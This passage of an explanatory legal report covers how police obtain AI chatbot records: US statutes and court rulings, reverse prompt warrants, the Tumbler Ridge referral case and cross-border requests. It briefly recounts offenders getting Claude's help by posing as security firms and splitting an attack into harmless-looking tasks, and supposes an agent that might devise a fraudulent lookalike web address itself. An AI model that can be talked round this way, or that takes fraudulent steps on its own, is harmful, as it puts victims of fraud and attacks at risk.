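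Legal scrutiny has so far fallen on OpenAI. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California's attorney general served the company with an investigative subpoena. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month.

The Porto case is simpler because a user started the agent. If the prompt asked for a web address one letter away from the supplier's, the prompt and the purchase together are strong evidence against whoever typed it. If the user asked only for help with unpaid invoices and the agent devised the rest, the prompt would be the user's best defence. The tool log would look the same in both cases, so investigators would need the prompt to tell them apart.

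### What the user meant

The Palisades Fire prosecution shows that chats can suggest a motive but leave it open to dispute. On 1 January 2025, a brush fire started in the hills above Los Angeles. Prosecutors said it smouldered underground for a week until high winds revived it as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people, according to Scripps News' *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson* (2026). They charged Jonathan Rinderknecht, a former Uber driver who had once lived in the area.

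Investigators identified Rinderknecht without ChatGPT. The agent who led the investigation testified that phone location data and security cameras had drawn attention to him, according to California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*. Rinderknecht had claimed he first noticed the fire from somewhere near the foot of a trail. The US Justice Department said data from his phone company showed he was in a clearing 30 feet from the fire.

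The chats helped prosecutors argue about the Palisades fire defendant's state of mind. Months before the fire, he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for pictures of a city engulfed in flames and floods, and cursed at it when it told him the scenes were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). He had asked it, "Why am I so angry all the time?" and complained to it about the wealthy. Prosecutors also had a screen recording in which he asked whether someone could be blamed for a fire that their cigarette had started, as *Prosecutors used ChatGPT logs as evidence in the Palisades fire trial* recounts. An agent told the jury that shortly after a search warrant was served, the defendant had asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from iCloud, according to MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web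 and AI use* (2026), a summary from a Maryland intelligence-sharing centre.

The defence said that Rinderknecht had not started the fire and had called the authorities when he saw it. In an email quoted by Fortune (2026), his lawyer, Steve Haney, dismissed the alleged motive, which was anger at having no date on New Year's Eve. Haney also pointed to a firefighter who testified that the ground was still smouldering on 2 January and that he had warned a supervisor. The chats could not help settle that part of the dispute, which was about how the first fire had become the second.

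Rinderknecht's first trial ended in a mistrial in June 2026, with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquittal. One juror told CBS LA that she did not think the ChatGPT logs proved anything, according to TechSpot (2026). A second jury convicted him on both arson counts on 20 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026). Juries do not give reasons, so it is not known how much weight the second jury gave to the chats.

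The pictures and the angry questions reflect a mood, and many people who feel the same way never set fire to anything. The cigarette question could come from an arsonist preparing an excuse or from a smoker afraid of having caused an accident. The question about deleting messages is more damaging because he asked it after a search, although an innocent person may also panic then. None of the prompts sets out a plan with a place, a time or a method.

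A prompt looks more like planning than curiosity when it contains something only the offender would know and the act follows it. In the Porto case, the user pasted in a genuine letter from the supplier. If the prompt also included the number of the bank account that later received the €84,000, curiosity would no longer explain it. The system's outputs matter too. If the system had warned that the request looked like fraud and the user had carried on, the user could hardly claim not to have understood.

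Searching for offenders by their questions works much less well. Suppose one chatbot user in a million asks in a given week who is to blame for a fire started by a cigarette. With a billion weekly users, that is a thousand people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with any crime. The question becomes useful evidence only after something else, such as a phone's location, has narrowed the thousand people to one.

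Users also misdescribe their purposes. Offenders have a reason to lie because chatbots refuse some requests. The people behind GTG-1002 got Claude's help partly by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. But a crime novelist may type something that looks like a confession. Investigators therefore cannot take an innocent explanation or an apparent confession in a prompt at face value.

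### What a court needs to know

A party that relies on a chat record in court must first show that it is genuine. US courts apply Evidence Rule 901, which most states have adopted in some form. It requires the party to offer enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the party claims it is. This is a low bar, and the jury still decides how much the item proves. The rule came up in September 2026 in the Ohio murder trial of Caleb Flynn, where jurors heard an AI-generated song, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Generated Song Played in Murder Trial Raises Questions* (2026). Proving where such a song came from does not settle what, if anything, it shows about a killing.

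The law firm WSHB expects defence lawyers to challenge AI chat logs on points including the log's authenticity, its chain of custody, who was using the account, login records, the company's deletion policy, and the context of the conversation.

Police often find the conversations on a suspect's phone and do not need to get them from the provider. Finding them on a device the suspect carried helps show who wrote them. But a screenshot or screen recording contains only what somebody chose to capture, and a person can edit an image. The provider's copy is harder for a user to tamper with, and a company employee can certify how its systems made it. Having both copies is better evidence of authenticity than having one, since a forger would have to alter two separate records in the same way.

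It is harder to show that a record is complete. A provider may have deleted the first half of a conversation and kept the second because a classifier flagged that part. A system with memory may have based its answer on chats from months earlier that no longer exist. Asking the system the same question again does not fill the gap, because it may answer differently. Suppose the Montreal user had begun by explaining that the furniture maker had hired them to test its staff with fake invoices. If only the later request survived, the record would look like proof of fraud. Defendants therefore also have an interest in longer storage, at least of their own chats.

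Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. When a provider exports a file, it can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The police, the laboratory and the defence can use the hash to confirm that they have the same file. A hash cannot show that the log was accurate before the export, so the court depends on the provider for that.

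An AI provider usually has no stake in the outcome of an investigation, but in the Hugging Face case the provider, OpenAI, was itself under scrutiny. OpenAI stated that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. METR also described the company as forthcoming. But METR had to request each set of data because it could not retrieve any from OpenAI's systems itself, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. A prosecutor whose suspect controlled the records in this way would want a search warrant rather than voluntary cooperation.

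### Who stays out of the records

Capable offenders can avoid leaving chat records under their own names by running a model on their own computer, which leaves nothing with any provider, or by using a stolen account. A law requiring providers to retain records would not prevent either. When an account is stolen, longer storage would preserve the thief's activity mixed with the victim's private work.

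So retention would mostly catch people who do not expect an investigation, such as those who act on impulse, those who confide in a chatbot, and fraudsters with little technical skill. Rinderknecht and Zhou typed their thoughts into ordinary accounts.

Skilled offenders do use logged services, however. In Anthropic's September report, suspected state spies, commercial spyware companies and professional extortionists all ran at least part of their operations on Claude. Some offenders were also careless. The operator of a shop for stolen payment cards left the address of their own server exposed. Presumably these offenders thought the convenience and quality of a hosted model were worth the risk. A retention law might drive some of them away, starting with the most cautious. Every case in the report except one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's less capable models,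 which suggests that many of these offenders could have managed with a substitute.

Nobody knows how many offenders have already switched to running their own models. Anthropic can count only the offenders it detected using Claude, so its figures leave these people out. The mix of skilled and unskilled offenders in its reports is therefore weak evidence of the mix among criminals in general.

The Montreal fraudster falls between the two groups. A throwaway email address and a prepaid card hid the fraudster's name, but the IP address was a real one in the city, and the prompt contained the supplier's letter. If the provider still has the record, Montreal police can ask the internet company for the customer's name, search the home, and look for the same letter on a laptop there.

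## Who can obtain the records in the provider's home country?

A company in California holds the record that could lead police from Porto to a home in Montreal, and it may release that record only as US law allows. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, sets out when certain companies may disclose their customers' data and what the government must show to compel disclosure. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, even if a statute permits them. The Act predates the web, and judges have only begun to apply either law to chatbots. Portuguese police cannot use these procedures themselves, so the demands discussed in this section come from American investigators, perhaps acting on their behalf.

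### How the Stored Communications Act works

The Act prohibits a company it covers from disclosing the contents of a customer's communications to anyone, or giving other customer records to the government, unless one of the Act's exceptions applies.

The US Stored Communications Act covers providers of two kinds of service. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets users send and receive messages. Counsel Stack's copy of *18 U.S.C. § 2711* defines a remote computing service as one that offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. Congress was thinking of firms that processed payrolls for other businesses in the 1980s, but cloud storage also fits the definition. Many companies now provide both kinds of service.

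Section 2703 gives the government three main ways to compel a covered company to disclose records. Each requires more from the investigator than the one before and gives access to more of them.

| Legal demand | What investigators must show | What it opens | In the Porto case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | That the data are relevant to an investigation; a judge usually does not approve it in advance | Name, address, login times, IP addresses, payment details | The throwaway email address, the prepaid card, the Montreal IP address |
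| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts that give a judge reasonable grounds to think the records relevant and material | Other records that are not content | Device details and a fuller history of the account's use |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, before a judge | Everything, including content | The supplier's letter, the prompt, the finished email |

If investigators could name the account, a subpoena would therefore be enough to find the Montreal connection. They could take the IP address to the internet company and wait to read the conversation until they had a suspect.

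The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so a cautious provider would probably ask for a warrant before releasing a safety flag such as "possible impersonation". The log entry showing the purchase of the false web address is harder to classify, since the registrar has the same information in an ordinary sales record.

By the letter of the Act, the government needs only a subpoena, not a warrant, to get communications that a company has stored for more than 180 days, as long as it notifies the customer. In 1986 people downloaded their mail, so a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. McCutcheon (2024), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, regards the distinction as unprincipled and unconstitutional. Pell and Salgado (2026) write in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that, on some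 readings of the Act, police also don't need a warrant for content that the user has already opened. Both exceptions would matter a lot for chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude keep saved chats until the user deletes them, so most of a long-standing user's history is more than 180 days old. If a law made providers keep every chat for a year, about half of the stored chats would be more than 180 days old at any time.

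A court ruling has closed most of this gap in practice. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a provider, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government read them without a warrant. Large technology companies then began asking for a warrant for content nationwide, as OpenAI's US company does. xAI's policy is less clear. According to Pfefferkorn, the company asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

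### Emergencies

A provider may also voluntarily give content to the authorities without an order if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, according to the text of section 2702 of the Act on FindLaw. Congress loosened this standard in 2002 by removing two words. The earlier version required a provider to "reasonably" believe in an "immediate" danger, according to the amendment notes on govinfo, the US government's publishing site.

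The emergency exception permits disclosure but never requires it. The recipient must be a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so a company that wants to warn a foreign force about a conversation may have to go through the FBI. If an employee in California had opened the flag on the false email and wanted to send the conversation to the police, the exception would not have covered it, because a fraud over €84,000 puts nobody's life in danger. Another exception lets a company report content that seems to concern a crime, but only if the company came across it inadvertently, which is hard to argue when the content was found by a system built to look for abuse. A provider would probably have to argue that the user had consented to disclosure through its terms of service.

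### Does the Act cover a chatbot?

These rules apply to an AI company only if it is one of the two kinds of provider. Otherwise, the Act neither requires police to get a warrant for chats nor stops the company from disclosing them voluntarily. The Act also would not block private parties in civil suits from subpoenaing the chats, as courts have generally found it does when a covered provider holds the content.

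Pfefferkorn argued in a March 2026 lecture at Harvard that the Act applies, citing the rulings on web traffic and an argument by Pell and Salgado, based on the Act's legislative history, that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication even if no second person receives it. If prompts and outputs are contents, the company that carries and processes them appears to be an electronic communication service, a remote computing service or both. Remote computing service seems the more natural label, since a user who sends a text to be rewritten on the provider's machines is doing roughly what a business did in 1986 when it sent its payroll data to an outside company for processing.

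The government has behaved as if it agreed. When Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, sought its warrant to OpenAI in 2025, the agent's affidavit cited the Act as the source of the court's power. It listed the provisions for both kinds of provider without choosing between them. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok from xAI, though that warrant remains sealed. Pfefferkorn reads the OpenAI affidavit as close to a concession, but notes that the agent may simply have copied a template for email warrants. That caveat seems right. By getting warrants, the government avoided the question of whether it needed them.

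Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) summarises a panel of lawyers who also thought the Act probably applies to many chatbots, but conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. Two parts of the text could support such a ruling. For an electronic communication service, the warrant rule protects content in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery, or a backup. A chat history that the user returns to for months is not clearly either. For a remote computing service, the Act protects content only if the provider has no authority to read it for purposes other than storage and processing. Most of the big chatbots train on consumer chats by default, and a user who has accepted those terms has arguably given the provider that authority. The argument would be weaker for business customers, whose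 contracts usually rule out training.

If AI companies won the argument that they are covered providers, there would be a drawback for them and their foreign users. Pervaiz (2026) points out in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the same definitions shape other government powers. One is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which US intelligence agencies compel providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A company that insists it is a covered provider in order to demand warrants may find it harder to deny that status when an intelligence agency seeks its help under Section 702.

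Pell and Salgado want Congress to settle the matter by replacing the exceptions with a single warrant rule for all content and redefining processing services to suit modern systems. They would let courts exclude evidence the government obtained in breach of the rules, which the Act does not currently provide for. They also discuss criminal defendants, who may need a stranger's messages to prove their innocence but face the same ban on disclosure as everyone else.

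### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

Where the Act does not apply or leaves gaps, access to the records depends on the Constitution. The government carries out a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable, and a search usually requires a warrant. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in information they voluntarily give to a third party. The 1976 case that set the precedent concerned a customer's bank records. Under a broad reading of this third-party doctrine, the Constitution would let a company give the government anything a person types into its chatbot, without a warrant.

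The Court began to limit the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, because the records were so revealing and because people need a phone to take part in modern life. It called the ruling narrow, and lower courts disagreed about how far it reached.

The U.S. Supreme Court took the next step on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, and the police did not know who he was. They got a warrant requiring Google to hand over data in three stages. Google first produced anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers then picked out some of the phones and received two hours of movements for each.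 Finally, Google named the three users on a shorter list. One was Okello Chatrie, who was later convicted. The other two apparently had nothing to do with the robbery, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law.

The justices held, by six votes to three, that the police carried out a search when they obtained the location data, even though it covered only a short period and Google held it. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within some twenty metres. The Court compared these records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when the files are on Google's servers. It did not decide whether the warrant was adequate, and sent that question back to the appeals court.

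A chat log is easy to add to that list of private papers. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, a note for defence lawyers, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) call it the purest example of what the Court was describing. They still warn against relying on *Chatrie* alone, because it concerns location, and recommend combining it with *Warshak*, which concerns the content of stored messages.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the Court as asking whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the user shared them because they wanted the company to see or use them. Chats plainly meet the first condition. On the second, a prosecutor can argue that a person who types a prompt wants the company's system to read it and answer, whereas a person who asks Google for directions does not much care whether Google keeps the route.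 The user can reply that they want software to process the words, as a spam filter or a translation program does, and do not expect an employee or a detective to read them. That reply is probably good enough for an ordinary chat but weaker for an agent that passes data among several companies' tools. The Perkins Coie panel thought that the number of parties with access could undermine the user's claim.

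State courts have ruled differently on search engines, the closest older technology to AI chatbots. Colorado's supreme court held in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that people have a privacy interest in their Google search history under the state constitution. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their search records (Fallon 2026). *Kurtz* was decided before *Chatrie* and now looks open to challenge, but the U.S. Supreme Court has not overruled it.

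As of May 2026, no federal court had decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat histories, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Investigators had mostly avoided the issue by getting warrants. In *United States v. Kim* that June, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. The defendant had used AI tools to research his case and said the search would expose his defence. The judge left him free to claim legal privilege over particular items later. In another Manhattan case, a judge held that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged.

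Which law protects a chat matters in practice because a court can exclude evidence that police obtained in breach of the Fourth Amendment, but not evidence they obtained in breach of only the Act. Exclusion is uncertain even when police breach the Fourth Amendment. The trial judge in *Chatrie* thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

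The difference is even greater for the user in Montreal. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. It may not protect a foreigner abroad whose chats are on a US server either. The Act has no such limit, and a federal appeals court held in *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011) that it protects foreign citizens' emails on American servers. So for most of the world's chatbot users, the dispute over two definitions from 1986 may matter more than *Chatrie*.

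*Chatrie* may also raise the legal standard for obtaining some account metadata. ZwillGen (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, expects that the middle-level court order will no longer always be enough for the most sensitive kinds, and that police may need a warrant instead.

### Starting from the words instead of the suspect

Everything so far assumes that investigators know which account they want. The Porto investigators have only the email and its stray line, so they would need a reverse search to find the account.

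The 2025 warrant to OpenAI in the child-safety case is the first publicly known attempt in a US federal investigation to identify a user by a prompt. Agents were looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material, and knew only an online username. The administrator had shared prompts with an undercover agent, including one unrelated to the crime that asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had passed on the answer. The warrant required OpenAI to supply the names, login details, session history and IP addresses for April 2025 of whoever had entered that prompt on about 18 April and received that answer. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, and the government later arrested a suspect.

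Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly drawn. The affidavit already gave good reason to link the unknown user to the sites, and two long, specific answers are unlikely to match anyone else's. By contrast, a demand for everyone who searched for a street address before a fire there might identify the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

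If the Porto police requested a search for the whole email, with the supplier's name, the invoice and the new bank account, it would probably return one account and resemble the *Star Trek* warrant. A search for "Here is a firmer version that keeps the friendly tone" would return everyone who had asked for a sterner letter and received that phrase. The provider would search the same stored conversations in the same way each time, but the number of innocent people on the list would differ, and investigators cannot always predict that number.

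Judges disagree about whether such warrants can be valid at all. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are general warrants, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to prohibit. *Chatrie* neither adopted nor rejected that view. Laperruque and Ringrose set out the main remaining possibilities. Courts could demand probable cause against every person in the results, which would rule out most reverse searches. They could accept a likelihood that each person is a suspect or a witness, as Justice Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing. Or they could decide case by case. The witness theory does not carry over well to chatbots, because asking for a firm letter does not make someone a witness to the robbery, whereas a person whose phone was beside the credit union may have seen the robber.

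Ohm objects to reverse searches on constitutional grounds and also argues, in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), that the Act as it stands probably does not authorise them. The text offers some support, since it refers to records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which is an odd way to describe a search through millions of accounts. The opposing reading is that a warrant may describe a customer by what they typed, just as it may describe a house by its address. That reading suits the *Star Trek* warrant, whose description pointed to one person, but it is much less convincing when police do not know whether the description fits one person or five hundred.

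Ohm would add a Section 2703A to the Act that bans all reverse searches except the kinds Congress names, beginning with geofence warrants. Police would have to be investigating a serious crime and show that they needed the search, as they do for a wiretap. A judge would supervise each stage, and the law would cap how many people the company could name. Searches by prompt would stay illegal until Congress added them. This would block the *Star Trek* warrant along with the bad ones, which is a real loss in a case about child abuse. A rule that let police search for a text only if it was long and distinctive enough to belong to one account would have allowed that warrant, but somebody would have to judge the text before seeing the results.

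Until Congress or the courts act, individual judges and companies decide who can obtain the records. Pfefferkorn doubts that judges will be strict, given how many approved keyword and location warrants, and asks whether prosecutors will seek out lenient judges. Pfefferkorn also asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant that targeted prompts about protest, abortion or immigration status. A gag order can keep users from learning of a demand in time to object, so for many users the company would be the only party able to resist.

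### How often governments ask

OpenAI reported few government requests for user data when it began publishing the numbers. Its report for the second half of 2024 counted 71, about twice as many as in the first half, according to Pfefferkorn. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and Pfefferkorn still called the volume of requests "shockingly minuscule" in the 2026 lecture.

The 2024 count predates the first publicly known federal warrant, so it is a poor guide to the present. *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (Winston & Strawn, 2025) reports that Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, expects "a lot more warrants" like that one. Google's experience also suggests that requests increase once investigators learn that a company can answer a certain kind of question.

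A company's count also leaves out much of the police use of chats. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect gave officers the passcode to a phone, and they found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. OpenAI had no part in that search, so it had nothing to report.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's failure to make a referral in one Canadian case has had more influence on the debate than any of the warrants.

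In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold for a referral. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February.

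Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI discovered the second account, and passed it to the police, only after the authorities had published the shooter's name.

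OpenAI had set its own reporting threshold, which was arguably stricter than the Act's emergency exception, because the exception has not required an immediate danger since 2002. But the exception still covers only emergencies that require disclosure "without delay", so it may not have covered a report in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. A provider worried about liability could cite that wording to justify not reporting.

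O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers may now refer a user who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account that it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of it came before the shooting. However, nobody reviewed the old flag again, so the new criteria did not affect it.

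To address that gap, Solomon asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to send it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Solomon that the reassessment was already under way. OpenAI can review only conversations that still exist, and it keeps flagged content longer than other deleted chats. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

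In Strasbourg, a referral did reach the police, and armed officers responded. Raising the threshold for referrals risks another Tumbler Ridge, but lowering it sends armed officers to more people who may have meant nothing by what they typed. The referral of Darren Zhou in Florida went better than the Strasbourg and Tumbler Ridge cases, largely because the police had evidence from outside ChatGPT. Three cases are too few to show how often referrals are right. That would take figures on how many users a company reports and what the police find. In the letter, O'Leary promised work on transparency but gave no such figures.

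### The ruling of 3 December 2026

Survivors, witnesses and the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI for negligence in federal court in California. OpenAI and Altman asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to keep documents in the case secret, including the shooter's chats. She refused on 3 December and ordered the documents released on 8 December with narrow redactions, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a Canadian Press report. Chats about making weapons and explosives are excluded from that release while the two sides propose how to file them under seal.

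OpenAI argued, among other things, that the Stored Communications Act prohibits disclosure. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

That finding is narrow. The judge was deciding whether the public could see papers in a civil case, and US courts presume that it can unless a party gives specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. OpenAI had asked for a blanket seal on conversations that the press had already described at length, so its position was weak even before it mentioned the Act. The finding means only that the company did not prove its point on this motion. It does not establish that the Act excludes chatbots, and other judges are free to disagree. No police force was asking for anything. The RCMP had not requested secrecy, the province opposed it, and nobody in British Columbia had come forward to claim a privacy interest.

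Still, a prosecutor who wanted chats on a subpoena, or a lawyer in a divorce, could now cite a federal judge who was not persuaded that the Act covers ChatGPT. OpenAI would then have to argue in full that ChatGPT fits the Act's definitions, an argument it did not win here. It has reason to do so because its own warrant policy rests partly on the Act. If a living user objected to a police demand made without a warrant, a court would also have to consider *Warshak* and *Chatrie*, and the government would have to justify the search.

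## How does a request cross a border, and how long does it take?

The police in Porto cannot apply to a US judge themselves, so someone in the United States has to seek the warrant for them. The traditional way to arrange this is mutual legal assistance.

### From Porto to California and back

1. The Porto police take the case to the public prosecutor, who directs criminal investigations in Portugal. Their account of it has to persuade an American reader, so it must explain why they believe a crime took place and why the provider's records should contain evidence of it.
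2. The prosecutor sends the request to the Prosecutor General's Office in Lisbon, which handles such requests for the whole country. Staff there check it and have it translated into English.
3. Lisbon sends it to the Office of International Affairs at the US Justice Department, which compares it with US law. Portugal typically has to show that the act is a crime in both countries, and a warrant for chats needs probable cause. If the facts are thin, the American lawyers send questions back, and the request waits until Porto answers them.
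4. A US prosecutor applies for the warrant in a federal court, under a statute on foreign requests (18 U.S.C. § 3512).
5. An American agent serves the warrant on the provider, whose legal team finds and exports the records.
6. The file returns through Washington and Lisbon to Porto.

Fraud is a crime in both countries, so the Porto request should pass that test. Probable cause is harder to show, because European prosecutors' own law does not use that standard. In the survey by Europol and Eurojust, 14% of EU judicial authorities named drafting the request as one of their three main problems with countries outside the EU, and 37% complained that the replies were often incomplete.

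A Canadian police officer described the same process to a parliamentary committee some years ago, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. Specialists in the police force and the justice department first tried to draft papers that would suit the other country. The FBI or another foreign force then put them before a second judge. Results from the foreign warrant could take 30 to 50 days, but the whole process could take 18 months, which the officer called "not uncommon, sadly". Even at 50 days, the warrant stage was less than a tenth of that total, and most of the time went on drafting and on waiting in offices.

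In the Porto case, Portugal must also ask Canada, because only a Canadian internet company can identify who was using the Montreal IP address. Portugal cannot send that request until the American answer arrives, so two requests of ten months each would take 20 months.

### Measured delays

The ten-month figure is now dated. It comes from a review group appointed by the US president, which estimated in December 2013 that requests to the United States took about that long on average. A Council of Europe assessment from 2013 and 2014 put response times at six to 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a guide by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis.

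Newer figures don't suggest that the treaty route has become faster since 2013. The European practitioners who complained in 2025 said that getting content takes several months to over a year. PolicyRisk, an unsigned reference site and a weaker source, gives an average of 12 to 24 months for requests to the United States. In the Europol and Eurojust survey, which covers 2024, 73% of judicial authorities named the length of the procedure as one of their main problems with countries outside the EU, compared with 38% for requests between EU members. All of these are estimates or opinions from people who handle requests, and the survey had only 63 judicial responses. Given these figures, ten months is a reasonable assumption for a request that goes fairly well.

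### Asking the company directly

Police often avoid the treaty by asking the company to cooperate voluntarily. The US Stored Communications Act allows companies to give foreign police account metadata, because its limits on disclosing metadata apply only when the recipient is an American authority. Its ban on disclosing content applies regardless of who asks.

European police now rely mainly on direct requests, and 57% of the officers in the Europol and Eurojust survey used them more than any other kind of request. Companies answered 76% of EU requests successfully in 2024, in a sample that included Google, Meta and TikTok but no company whose main product is a chatbot. In the police survey, 8% of officers listed AI platforms among the services most relevant to their investigations, up from none the year before.

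A direct request usually takes weeks. Ottawa's police chief, Eric Stubbs, said investigators waited 12 days to 11 weeks for data on six social media accounts that allegedly spread sexual deepfakes, according to The Deep Dive's *Why Bill C-22 Still Gives Police Warrantless Reach*.

The weakness of this method is that companies can refuse. OpenAI's US company may answer a foreign order if it would be valid and compulsory for a company in the requesting country, and if disclosure is consistent with US law, human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. Otherwise it sends foreign police back to the treaty or another channel between governments. National law can also block this method. It lets authorities collect data from foreign companies this way in 14 of the 27 EU countries, does not allow it in four, and has no explicit rule in the other nine.

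If the Californian provider cooperated, the Porto police could get the Montreal IP address within weeks. They could then ask Canada for the customer's name while US authorities were still reviewing the request for the chats, so the two long waits would overlap.

### CLOUD Act agreements

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, lets the US government sign agreements under which police in a partner country can get content without the treaty, by serving their own orders directly on American companies. The act lifts the ban on disclosure for those orders. According to Compliance Hub's *The CLOUD Act*, an order must target specific people or accounts, rest on credible facts, and be open to review by a judge or another independent authority. Bulk collection is forbidden. A reverse search would probably not qualify because it names no account.

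The United Kingdom's agreement has been in force since October 2022 and Australia's since January 2024. Neither helps the Porto police, because they can't get an order from a British or Australian court. If the furniture maker had been in Leeds, British police could have ordered the chats from California themselves, provided they could name the account. The British order would have set the deadline, because the agreements leave such details to each country's own law.

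Access under these agreements depends on who the user is. ICCLR (2022), a criminal law institute in Vancouver, explains that under a deal between Canada and the United States, access would depend on the target's citizenship and residence rather than where the company stores the data. For example, American police could not use the deal to obtain a Canadian citizen's data.

The agreements appear to cover AI providers, since OpenAI names them in its policy as one way for foreign police to obtain data. But the agreements exist to lift the ban in the Stored Communications Act, and the Californian ruling of 3 December left open whether the Act covers ChatGPT. If it does not, there is no statutory ban, and a US company could give chats to foreign police whenever it chose.

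British authorities sent over 20,000 requests to American companies under their agreement in two years, or about 27 a day, according to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, which opposes a Canadian deal. The great majority were for intercepting live communications, so the total is a poor guide to how often police request stored chats. It does show how quickly requests can increase once police no longer have to go through another government. A Lawfare piece, by contrast, argues that Canada needs such an agreement more than it needs any new surveillance power, citing Britain's experience with terrorism, fraud and extortion.

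Canada and the United States began negotiating an agreement in March 2022 and were still negotiating in May 2026, according to Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026). Its author, Kate Robertson, warns that an agreement could let the FBI carry out wiretaps and hack phones in Canada. Access to stored chat logs would be a much smaller concession, but the two governments are negotiating both powers together.

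### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, a prosecutor in one EU country has been able to send a European Production Order directly to a provider's office or representative in another. The provider must answer within ten days, or within eight hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. Companies that ignore the rules risk fines of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). A company without an office in the EU must appoint a legal representative there, and ZwillGen notes that the Regulation can apply even to a company with no servers in Europe.

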